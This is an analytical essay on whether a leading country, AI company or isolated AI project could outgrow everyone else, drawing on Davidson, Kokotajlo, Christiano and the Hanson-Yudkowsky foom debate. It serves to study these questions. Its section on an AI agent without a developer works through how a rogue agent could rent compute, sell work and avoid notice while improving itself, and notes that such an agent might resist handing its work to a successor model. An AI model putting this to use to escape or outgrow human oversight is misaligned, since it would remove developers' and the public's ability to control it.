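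Growth would be superexponential, meaning that its percentage rate would keep rising. Davidson's illustrative curves use the k = 2 law, under which the country that starts out largest eventually produces almost everything. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

Suppose the law holds and one country has 60% of world output, while the rest of the world, acting as a single economy, has 40%. By the time the leader has 90%, its output has grown 16-fold and everyone else's 2.7-fold. To reach 99%, the leader has to grow almost 200-fold while the others only triple, so the others become economically insignificant without ever getting poorer.

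Davidson considers four objections.

Countries that trade with each other grow more like one large economy than several small ones. The United States has about 25% of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the US could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he reckons that a similar increase would take the US to about 70%. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

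No country makes everything it needs. If the US stopped trading tomorrow, it would have to work out for itself how the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson accepts that a sudden break might cut output to a third. But an economy that doubled every year would recover from that in about 19 months, and a country could avoid most of the damage by withdrawing gradually. It could also use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate better terms.

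Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. Davidson finds this kind of diffusion the most convincing objection to the claim that growth widens a lead.

If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members of a bloc might therefore refuse to set this precedent. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop them if they shared an ideology or could make binding promises, and a national government could prevent part of its own economy from breaking away.

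Unlike the other objections, diffusion undermines the assumption that a country's growth depends on its own size. Suppose all countries can use one another's discoveries, so that each one's percentage growth rate depends on the *world's* output. Growth still accelerates, but every country grows at the same rate, so a country with 60% of world output stays at 60%.

Stopping diffusion would also be expensive. AI labour is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, and most of these are outside the US. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services abroad. An AI system made in California might show workers in an existing German factory how to build better robots, and those robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that would make both countries richer, and American companies might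 lose the business to Chinese rivals.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to block diffusion. He isn't sure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely route is for the US and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try.

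Davidson considers a single company less likely to succeed but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to build up more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up. If it started with $1 trillion of equipment and had nine months, it would have to double that equipment every month to exceed the world's $400 trillion. At Davidson's estimate of about one doubling a year just after AGI, it would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that such a company might have much better AI by the time it began building, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

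### Does copying speed up when growth does?

Davidson's critics argue that he overrates diffusion. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already argued against a similar view. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes it as the view that trade and stolen technology would keep other projects close behind any leader as long as growth was gradual.

In the comments on Davidson's article, Kokotajlo objected that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI sped up progress in China 100-fold, engineers elsewhere would still need about as long as they do now to take apart a new Chinese product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected less to leak, because there would be no human employees to bribe or hire away.

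Davidson replied that goods would also be shipped and adopted much faster. He saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since someone copying a product has extra clues.

Davidson and Kokotajlo turned out to be imagining different situations. Davidson assumed that other countries would also have powerful AI, perhaps rented from the leader. Kokotajlo assumed that the leader's AI would be far better than anyone else's for months or years.

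Suppose that people take a year to copy a new technology without AI, and that the leader makes progress 100 times as fast as it does today.

| How much AI speeds up the copiers | Time to copy | Leader's progress meanwhile, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12 months | 100 |
| 10-fold | 5 weeks | 10 |
| 100-fold | 4 days | 1 |

Copiers keep pace with a leader's growth only if they speed up as much as it does. Those with slightly worse AI might come close to doing so. But in a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, a project six months behind the leader at the height of an AI-driven acceleration does research roughly a hundred times more slowly.

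Davidson conceded that a gap of that size could make reverse engineering too slow. He still thought followers might recover if progress in software levelled off while the leader had years of factory-building ahead. Kokotajlo expected the two phases to overlap, so that the leader would have an overwhelming industrial advantage by the time anyone else had comparable AI. Neither has direct evidence, because nothing comparable has happened.

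The argument also suggests that access to the leader's AI may matter more than access to its secrets. A German company that could rent the best AI for any purpose, including copying American products, would be in the bottom row. If the American developer refused to help with copying, the same company might be in the top row.

### How a delay in adoption becomes an income gap

A fixed delay can widen a gap even if no country benefits from being large. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, shows this with a model that treats an economy as a long list of tasks. Firms automate a task once a machine costs less than a person, and machines get steadily cheaper. As firms automate more tasks, growth accelerates.

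Poorer countries go through the same process later, because their wages are lower and machines cost them more to finance, power and maintain. If machines cost ten times as much relative to labour in a country as they do at the frontier, and machine costs halve every three years, that country automates each task about ten years later.

In the central scenario, automation takes 15 years to spread through the leading economies and raises their growth from 2% a year to 18%. Poorer countries get the same 16-point boost ten years late. To isolate the effect of the delay, Latham-Proença compares two versions of the same developing economy, one that gets the boost immediately and one that waits. The model's formulas give these results:

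| Years since the start | Income without the delay, relative to income with it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 4.4 |
| 25 | 4.95 |

The lag is ten years throughout, but the income gap grows until both versions have received the full boost. It then stays at a ratio of e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95, because nothing in the model closes it. Across the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China, the delay costs about $1.25 quadrillion in income over 25 years, discounted at 4% a year.

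These numbers depend heavily on the scenario. With a five-year delay, the final gap is 2.2. If machines take over only half of the work people initially do, growth reaches 7.7% instead of 18%, and the gap is 1.8. The 18% comes from another paper's simulation of a fully automated economy, and Latham-Proença doesn't present it as a forecast.

The ten-year delay has better support. According to historical research he cites, slow adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. He adds a few years because poorer countries also use a new technology less intensively once they have it. If they never come to use it as intensively, the model understates the gap.

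The model also partly answers the dispute over copying. The delay is the time it takes for falling machine costs to overcome a country's disadvantage, so it shortens if costs fall faster. If they halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the delay would be five years instead of ten. But this works only if everyone can buy the better machines, so a leader could prevent it by keeping them to itself.

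### AI that speeds up AI research

The same effect could happen much faster among AI developers. A developer can use its best model for research before anyone else can rent it, and the developer with the most compute can run the most copies and test the most ideas.

Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and a developer has an unreleased model that makes its research progress 50% faster. If it keeps the model to itself for six months, its algorithms improve 2.3-fold instead of 1.7-fold, a 32% advantage equal to three months of progress at the old pace. Releasing the model then lets rivals work faster too, but they still have to copy the methods the developer found in the meantime to remove the 32% advantage.

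Compute would become even more important if AI did most of the work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that, soon after AI can fully automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. A company with a tenth of a rival's compute could rent the same model but run only about a tenth as many automated researchers.

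Developers' own figures suggest that AI already does a good deal of research work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite several:

- Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its staff thought the model made them roughly four times as productive.
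- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Writing code is only part of research, and if it took up a third of a project's time, doing it eight times as fast would make the whole project only 1.4 times as fast. Self-reported gains are also unreliable, and technical workers METR surveyed reported smaller ones, of 1.4 to 2 times. A share that starts near zero can still be small after a 100-fold increase.

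Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. By this they mean that progress would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding staff and compute, which corresponds to k above 1. They follow the feedback around a loop:

1. More research effort produces better algorithms. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.
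2. Better algorithms produce more capable models. An increase in efficiency of about 15% adds one point to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.
3. More capable models make research more productive.

The loop sustains itself only if the productivity gain in the third step is at least as large as the efficiency gain that started it. One extra point on the index must therefore make research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues use the gains that engineers report to estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. They conclude that the feedback isn't self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

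This conclusion is fragile. The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates besides the one they use. If research effort still triples each year, the alternatives give these thresholds:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Productivity gain needed per index point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | No |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 15% | No |
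| 3.5-fold | 13% | No |
| 10-fold | 7% | Yes |

The comparison is rough because some of these estimates cover only a model's initial training and others cover the whole process. But it shows that one published number is enough to reverse the conclusion.

OpenAI's 100-fold figure, by contrast, is evidence for a higher threshold. If developers are putting much more AI labour into research, total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, and each unit of effort is producing less progress. If effort grew fourfold a year while algorithms still improved threefold, the threshold would rise to 19%. Cunningham and colleagues kept the lower growth rate because AI labour is probably still a small part of research spending, but no developer has published the figures needed to check this.

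Even if the feedback starts to sustain itself, it may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of training that are easy to check and is then held back by the parts it can't improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's potential, for example, AI can make it at most twice as fast. A spurt would speed up the leader only temporarily, and followers could catch up once it ended. The gains might also be limited to skills that help with AI research, without making models much more useful to customers.

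Feedback below the threshold can't sustain itself, but it can still enlarge a lead. At 9%, each round of feedback adds almost 60% of the previous round's gain. Suppose one developer permanently increases its research effort by 10%. Its algorithms improve by 10%, then by another 6% because its models are better, then by 3%, and so on, for a total of about 24%. A rival that couldn't copy any of this would end up 24% behind instead of 10%. Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues say this is clearly already happening at individual companies.

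**Shared improvements.** Feedback can also be too weak to sustain itself within any one company but strong enough to do so across the industry. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that this can happen if developers share their improvements, so that each company benefits from the progress of all the others, including those with better models. AI progress could then accelerate without any developer pulling away, as in Davidson's example of countries that use one another's discoveries.

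So the same feedback could widen the gap between developers or leave it unchanged, depending on how much of it relies on unreleased models and secret methods. We can't tell which from the published figures on code and productivity, because they cover only work inside the leading companies.

### A constant lag does not mean a constant gap

If small developers have stayed, say, four months behind for two years, the gap is unchanged only if the frontier's percentage growth rate is unchanged too. The usual error is to infer a constant gap from the constant delay alone.

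The frontier's time horizon may already be growing faster than it used to. Latham-Proença cites METR estimates that it doubled about every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, but about every 131 days since 2023. A developer 120 days behind has 65% of the frontier's horizon at the slower rate and 53% at the faster one. METR warns that such estimates change with the choice of tasks, so the exact percentages aren't reliable.

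The opposite mistake is to assume that the lag will stay constant when progress accelerates. That depends on what triggers the acceleration. Suppose capability doubles every six months and a follower is six months behind, so the leader is twice as capable. Now AI research assistants make progress twice as fast:

- If both developers get the assistants on the same day, for instance because someone sells them to everyone, the follower needs only three months to cover the remaining distance. The lag halves and the ratio stays at two.
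- If each developer has to build its own assistants, the leader speeds up six months before the follower does. The lag stays at six months and the ratio rises to four.

To predict the gap, an analyst therefore needs to know whether the models developers sell are as useful for AI research as the ones they keep. If the two are about equally useful, acceleration mostly shortens the lag, but if developers keep the best research models to themselves, it mostly widens the ratio.

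The lead needn't keep widening indefinitely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that growth might speed up as AI takes over research, settle at a fast but steady rate once the generation time can't get any shorter, and finally slow down as AI approaches some limit. If a follower is always six months behind and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If capability later doubles every month, the ratio rises to 64 and stays there for as long as that pace lasts. Near the limit, it falls back towards one.

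## Judging a project or agent that is cut off from others

A follower that can buy the leader's products, copy its methods or hire its staff has a chance of keeping up. An isolated actor has to produce every improvement itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the late-2008 blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether such an actor could still end up ahead of everyone else.

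Both men expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project could use its intelligence to make itself smarter, and so become far more capable than anything else in the world. They called this "foom". Hanson thought that AI systems, their owners and their suppliers would speed up together, because each would depend on what the others invented.

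### A company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, whose staff use their tools to build better tools, then use those to build still better ones. The company sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

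The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team saw the future of computing more clearly than almost anyone, and used its own inventions in its work. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

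Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools, such as the mouse, left researchers' brains unchanged, and that the brain was the most important part of the process. An AI that improves its own thinking, he argued, also gets better at making the next improvement.

Engelbart's team is only one case, and it wasn't isolated, since it demonstrated its work in public. Its story is therefore more relevant to whether better tools lead to runaway growth than to whether secrecy helps.

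### What would keep an improvement local

Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and still share most of their genes, yet chimpanzees haven't kept up at all.

Hanson pointed out that chimpanzees couldn't copy humans' better brains. Useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so those brains could spread only as humans did. Humans can imitate each other, though, and the groups that first adopted farming and industry gained much less over their neighbours than humans had gained over chimpanzees. Hanson asked Yudkowsky what would stop one AI's discoveries from reaching the others, and why an AI with valuable discoveries wouldn't trade them.

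Yudkowsky answered that AI systems were too different from one another. In 2008, a programmer could buy a database of chess games but couldn't buy another program's learned understanding of chess. Even two copies of the same program might each learn about apples in a form that the other couldn't read. Improvements to a program's code would be equally hard to transfer, so whoever made them would keep the benefits.

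Hanson thought this variety was a sign that the field was young. New technologies often start in many incompatible forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on a standard. After that, people who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements.

Yudkowsky accepted that a lot depends on where a project's improvements come from. If most come from outside, he wrote, a 50% advantage inside one group won't snowball much. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a project makes some of the improvements it uses and gets the rest from others:

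| Share of improvements it makes itself | Effect on its progress if its own research becomes 50% faster | How much faster its research must become to make up for losing outside help |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% faster | 10 times |
| 50% | 25% faster | 2 times |
| 90% | 45% faster | 1.1 times |

Hanson's view fits the first row, where isolation is ruinous. Yudkowsky's fits the last, where a project hardly notices it.

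Hanson had made the same argument about other technologies in "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay that he quoted in the debate. Futurists often imagine space colonies or tiny factories that make everything they need. Hanson observed that it would be easier to build a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica than in space, and that hardly anyone wants to. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but small groups that trade do too, and they stay well ahead.

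Yudkowsky replied that computers often don't rely on specialised machines. Although sending data costs almost nothing, the typical computer in 2008 did its hard calculations on its own chips instead of sending them elsewhere. This example is much weaker now, because most people who use a large language model send their questions to a distant data centre.

### How much growth the argument needs

Hanson also doubted that any project could grow enough. He understood Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to unstoppable in about a week. Hanson measured capability by something like economic output. There are almost 10 billion people, and the AI would start far less capable than one of them, so he estimated that its capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Doing that in a week would mean doubling about every two and a half hours.

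Yudkowsky said this wasn't his claim. He expected the AI to take some years to reach a critical point. It would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop advanced nanotechnology, which would let it build almost anything without outside suppliers. He added that his argument would still hold if the fast phase lasted two years.

If those two to six orders of magnitude took two years, capability would double every five weeks to three and a half months. That sounds less extraordinary given that the frontier's effective compute doubles about every three months at the 14-fold yearly growth used in the earlier projections. Effective compute isn't the same as capability in Yudkowsky's sense, but the comparison shows that to get far ahead, a project has to grow much faster than its rivals, which may be growing rapidly too.

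A slower takeoff also gives other people time to react. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to stop it. Yudkowsky replied that people have previously kept projects secret for two years.

### Why the leading country doesn't run away

Yudkowsky later raised a difficulty for his own side of the argument in a 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. If knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country that knows the most should pull further ahead. He asks why this doesn't happen, and answers that knowledge soon crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had already produced.

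This is very close to Hanson's position. The two positions differ on whether AI projects will be like modern countries, which learn from each other all the time, or like separate species, which can't.

The Americas developed almost independently of Europe and Asia until 1492, and by then were behind them in many technologies, such as ironworking and ocean-going ships. Geography and the supply of farm animals probably contributed, so isolation may not be the main cause. But the example suggests that when knowledge can't spread, the larger population tends to benefit, and an isolated AI project is smaller than everyone else combined.

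Yudkowsky would say that counting minds is misleading. He argued that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to each other can't match one mind that has read all their papers and can connect them directly. His case for an isolated project therefore depends both on barriers to copying and on the project having a much better mind than its rivals, or one that improves much faster.

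### Taking without giving

The table above assumes that a project that stops sharing its innovations also stops receiving those of others. But in his 2019 essay on slow takeoffs, Kokotajlo argued that a leading project could keep its own innovations secret while still using everyone else's, and so lengthen its lead even if AI progress were gradual.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He made three main points:

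- Much of what the leader needs is also private. Other companies charge for their innovations, so the leader would have to buy them.
- Sales pay for growth. A company that won't sell its technology has less money for research and computing power than one that will.
- AI progress depends on energy, data, chips and other software, most of which come from the wider economy. The leader would need these even if every innovation were public.

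Kokotajlo accepted that the leader would have to buy things, but thought investors could pay for them. Some AI projects had already run for years without earning much, and he thought a company close to human-level AI would easily find rich backers. Armed forces routinely keep their technology to themselves, and a government could support a project for as long as it liked.

Whether the plan works depends on how quickly sales would have let the project grow. Suppose two projects each spend $10 billion on compute this year. One sells its best model and uses the revenue to triple its spending every year. The other keeps its best model for its own research, and its investors fund a 50% increase in spending every year. After two years, the seller spends $90 billion a year and the hoarder $22.5 billion. By then, the hoarder can keep up only if its secret methods make its compute four times as productive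 as the seller's, so its advantage has to double every year.

If the seller's spending grew only 1.8-fold a year, the hoarder's advantage would have to grow 1.2-fold a year. In the earlier example of an unreleased model that makes research 50% faster, the private advantage grows about 1.7-fold a year. That would be enough to beat the slower seller, but not the faster one.

Kokotajlo saw that rapid growth elsewhere might defeat his plan. If the world economy doubled every year, investors who earned nothing for three years would end up with an eighth of their original share of the world's wealth. Those who could afford to fund the leader at the start might no longer be able to.

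**Large computing budgets.** Kokotajlo suggested that a project could pull ahead by having more compute than any other. Christiano replied that having more than all the others combined would require a large share of the world's spending, which only a group of countries could afford. If having slightly more than the nearest rival were enough for a decisive advantage, investors would have made an enormous mistake by not pooling their money sooner. The two largely agreed about countries, since Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but they still disagreed about companies.

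**Uneven leaks.** Kokotajlo thought the leader would learn more of its rivals' secrets than they would learn of the leader's, because a company can keep a secret from the rest of the economy more easily than the rest of the economy can keep one from a company. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of passing it on in a given year, a secret known to 50 people in one project has a 39% chance of getting out within the year. A secret known to 1,000 people in a coalition of companies will almost certainly get out in that time.

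Christiano didn't see why AI would make isolation more important. Companies have always been able to protect their secrets by cutting themselves off, and they usually find it isn't worth it. Kokotajlo expected spying to become much more valuable, because AI would speed up research more than it sped up spying. A stolen secret would then save the thief more work.

Christiano and Kokotajlo didn't settle how long investors could replace revenue, or how uneven the leaks would be. But the choice between selling and hoarding has been less stark than their argument suggests. Kokotajlo noted that a company would willingly sell the use of its technology if buyers couldn't work out how to make it. Frontier developers now do this when they sell a model's answers and keep its weights and training methods secret. This brings in the revenue Christiano thought they would need while protecting many of the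 secrets Kokotajlo thought they would want to keep, although rivals can copy some of the model's capabilities through distillation.

Such a company is hard to catch, but it still depends on chip makers, customers, new recruits and published research. Its success would support Kokotajlo's claim that a leader can take more than it gives, but we could infer little from it about a project that gets nothing from outside.

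### An AI agent without a developer

An AI agent that operates on its own, with no company to maintain it or pay its bills, needs computing power, income, newer models and knowledge to keep pace with other AI systems. How much of this it loses depends on whether it is cut off only from its developer or from everyone.

| What it needs | Without a developer | Without any outside contact |
|---|---|---|
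| Computing power | Can rent it, if someone will deal with it | Has only the machines it started with |
| Income | Can sell its work | Has none |
| Newer models | Can download open-weight models, but not its old developer's closed ones | Has only what it can train itself |
| Knowledge | Can use published research and software | Has only what it already knows or discovers |

**Income and computing power.** In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make its planned changes to itself. It then finds work for which there is almost unlimited demand, and rents a huge amount of computing power. Half of this power earns enough to pay for all of it, leaving the other half free for self-improvement. Yudkowsky cautiously guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make the AI improve only ten times as fast. Even then, the planned changes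 would take five years instead of fifty, and each later improvement would benefit from all the extra hardware.

Suppose an agent uses an open-weight model that needs eight chips, and rents them for $4 an hour each. The server costs $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year. With batching, the server can run 50 copies of the agent at once, so each copy costs 64 cents an hour. If half the copies do paid work and half do research, each of the 25 working copies has to earn $1.28 an hour to cover the server.

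Competition could make that hard, even though many people earn far more than this for work that AI can do. Anyone else can download the same model, rent the same chips and offer the same service. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, described this kind of competition among digital copies of human workers. Their owners would keep making copies until a copy's work was worth little more than the cost of running it, and copies that owned no capital would earn only enough to survive.

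If competition pushed the price down to 70 cents an hour, the agent would have to keep 46 of its 50 copies at paid work, leaving four for research. If the price also fell by 20% because the agent had no owner to fix its mistakes or compensate customers for them, each copy would earn 56 cents an hour, and the agent would lose money even if all 50 worked full time.

A discount like this is plausible. Yudkowsky himself argued that people are often unemployed because employers don't trust strangers and find it expensive to check their work. Hanson thought AI developers should have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their systems caused. An agent without a developer would probably have trouble meeting that requirement.

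These prices are only examples, and an agent with a rare skill could charge more, but only if others couldn't get that skill by downloading the same model. Scale would also be a problem. Renting 10,000 servers would cost the agent in this example $2.8 billion a year, and under Yudkowsky's plan it would have to earn all of that with half of them. It would be hard to keep a business of that size from being noticed.

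An agent that kept its original model while newer ones came out would quickly fall behind. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR has estimated for the period since 2023, an agent that starts at the frontier will have about a seventh of the frontier's horizon after one year and about a fiftieth after two.

If recent lags persist, switching to new open-weight models would keep the agent within months of the frontier, but it would depend on companies that might stop publishing them. An agent with its own goals may also not want to hand over its work to a different model that might not share them. Yudkowsky recognised a similar problem with self-improvement, where an AI that doesn't fully understand its own workings could accidentally change its values while making itself more capable.

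**Knowledge.** An agent cut off from everyone would have to do all its own research. In the earlier growth model, where doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, an agent with a thousandth of the world's research effort would need about 63 years to make the progress everyone else makes in one. To keep up, it would have to get 1,000 times as much useful research out of each unit of computing power.

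Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky might think a sufficiently advanced mind could do this. But the agent would also need to be the only one with such a mind, because a company with an equally good model and a large data centre could run far more copies.

An agent that can trade and use published work might survive for a long time without a developer, but it would have no obvious way to overtake companies that can do the same things with more money. A completely isolated agent would have to make up for losing almost everything that drives progress elsewhere. Either agent could still do harm, because some kinds of harm require only a fixed level of ability.

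### What AI development since 2008 has shown

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of both men's predictions, concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall. Several of the predictions are directly relevant to whether an isolated project could win.

Hanson was right that AI designs would become more alike. Most leading systems now use neural networks, and many use the Transformer. An improvement to Transformers can help with language, images and speech at any company that learns about it. This removes much of the barrier that Yudkowsky expected to keep improvements local.

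The review also credits Hanson with predicting that AI systems would exchange learned knowledge easily. One commenter objected that two language models still can't directly share what they have learned, and another that developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones. These objections have some force for companies that train frontier models from scratch, but less for smaller developers, many of whom adapt an existing model.

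Computing power has also mattered more than Yudkowsky expected. He guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. The large advances since then have used far more computing power, which companies buy from chip makers with money from product sales and investors. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counted the size of these investments, and large projects' sales of their output to the world, as clear points for Hanson.

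Yudkowsky has suggested that AI needs so much computing power because human researchers aren't clever enough to find better methods. If so, a future AI might discover how to do much more with a small computer. Evidence about how humans build AI can't rule that out, but it gives little reason to expect it.

Yudkowsky did better on other questions. He expected AI to arrive before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer, while Hanson thought brain copies were slightly more likely to come first. Yudkowsky also dismissed Cyc, a project to build intelligence by entering millions of facts by hand, which Hanson considered promising. The same commenter credited Yudkowsky for expecting very general AI systems, and for expecting them sooner than Hanson did. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks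 much too long.

These successes support Yudkowsky's view of how powerful AI might become, but they don't show that one project could leave the rest behind. AI systems now help improve AI, as he expected, but they do so inside companies with thousands of employees, billions of dollars in revenue and suppliers worldwide.

The evidence is mixed on how much an isolated AI project would need human knowledge. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that AI can do without the knowledge people have built up over centuries. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow systems to do this. Language models, which can do a much wider range of things, learn from an enormous amount of human writing. An isolated project could collect that writing before cutting itself off, so needing human knowledge would become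 a serious problem only when it had to learn something new about the world.

### Evidence that could still separate the two views

In 2008, Hanson listed conditions that would let one competitor pull far ahead of the others. They include success that depends on a few crucial choices, little need for supplies from rivals, and few leaks of information. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list, so the two sides partly agree on what to look for.

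Hanson gives particular weight to whether progress is "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. He told AI Impacts that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and that even AlphaGo was no bigger than earlier jumps in computing. He said he could change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

The Transformer may be one. In the study of algorithmic progress described earlier, the switch to Transformers accounted for most of the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. If that estimate is roughly right, AI progress has been quite lumpy.

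A large advance doesn't help an isolated project unless the project can also keep it secret. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and its rivals adopted it. Reasoning models were another large advance, and rivals reproduced them within months. An advance would support Yudkowsky's view only if it were large and hard for others to copy, and helped its owner make the next one before they caught up.

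It would also help to know how much of a leading developer's yearly progress comes from its own secret work. Kokotajlo's argument will look stronger if companies that keep their best research models to themselves pull further ahead of similarly funded rivals, and Christiano's will look stronger if they lose ground to companies that sell more and reinvest the money. The comparison has to allow for differences in compute, because a richer company could pull ahead without keeping any secrets.

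Testing full isolation is harder. Researchers could give an AI system a fixed amount of computing power and no new information, and measure how long it kept improving its own methods. Hanson would expect the improvements to slow as the system ran out of easy ones. Yudkowsky would expect the same of a system that was still too weak, but he would expect improvements to accelerate once the system understood AI well enough to redesign itself. A slowdown today would therefore be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, while a sustained acceleration would be strong evidence for it.
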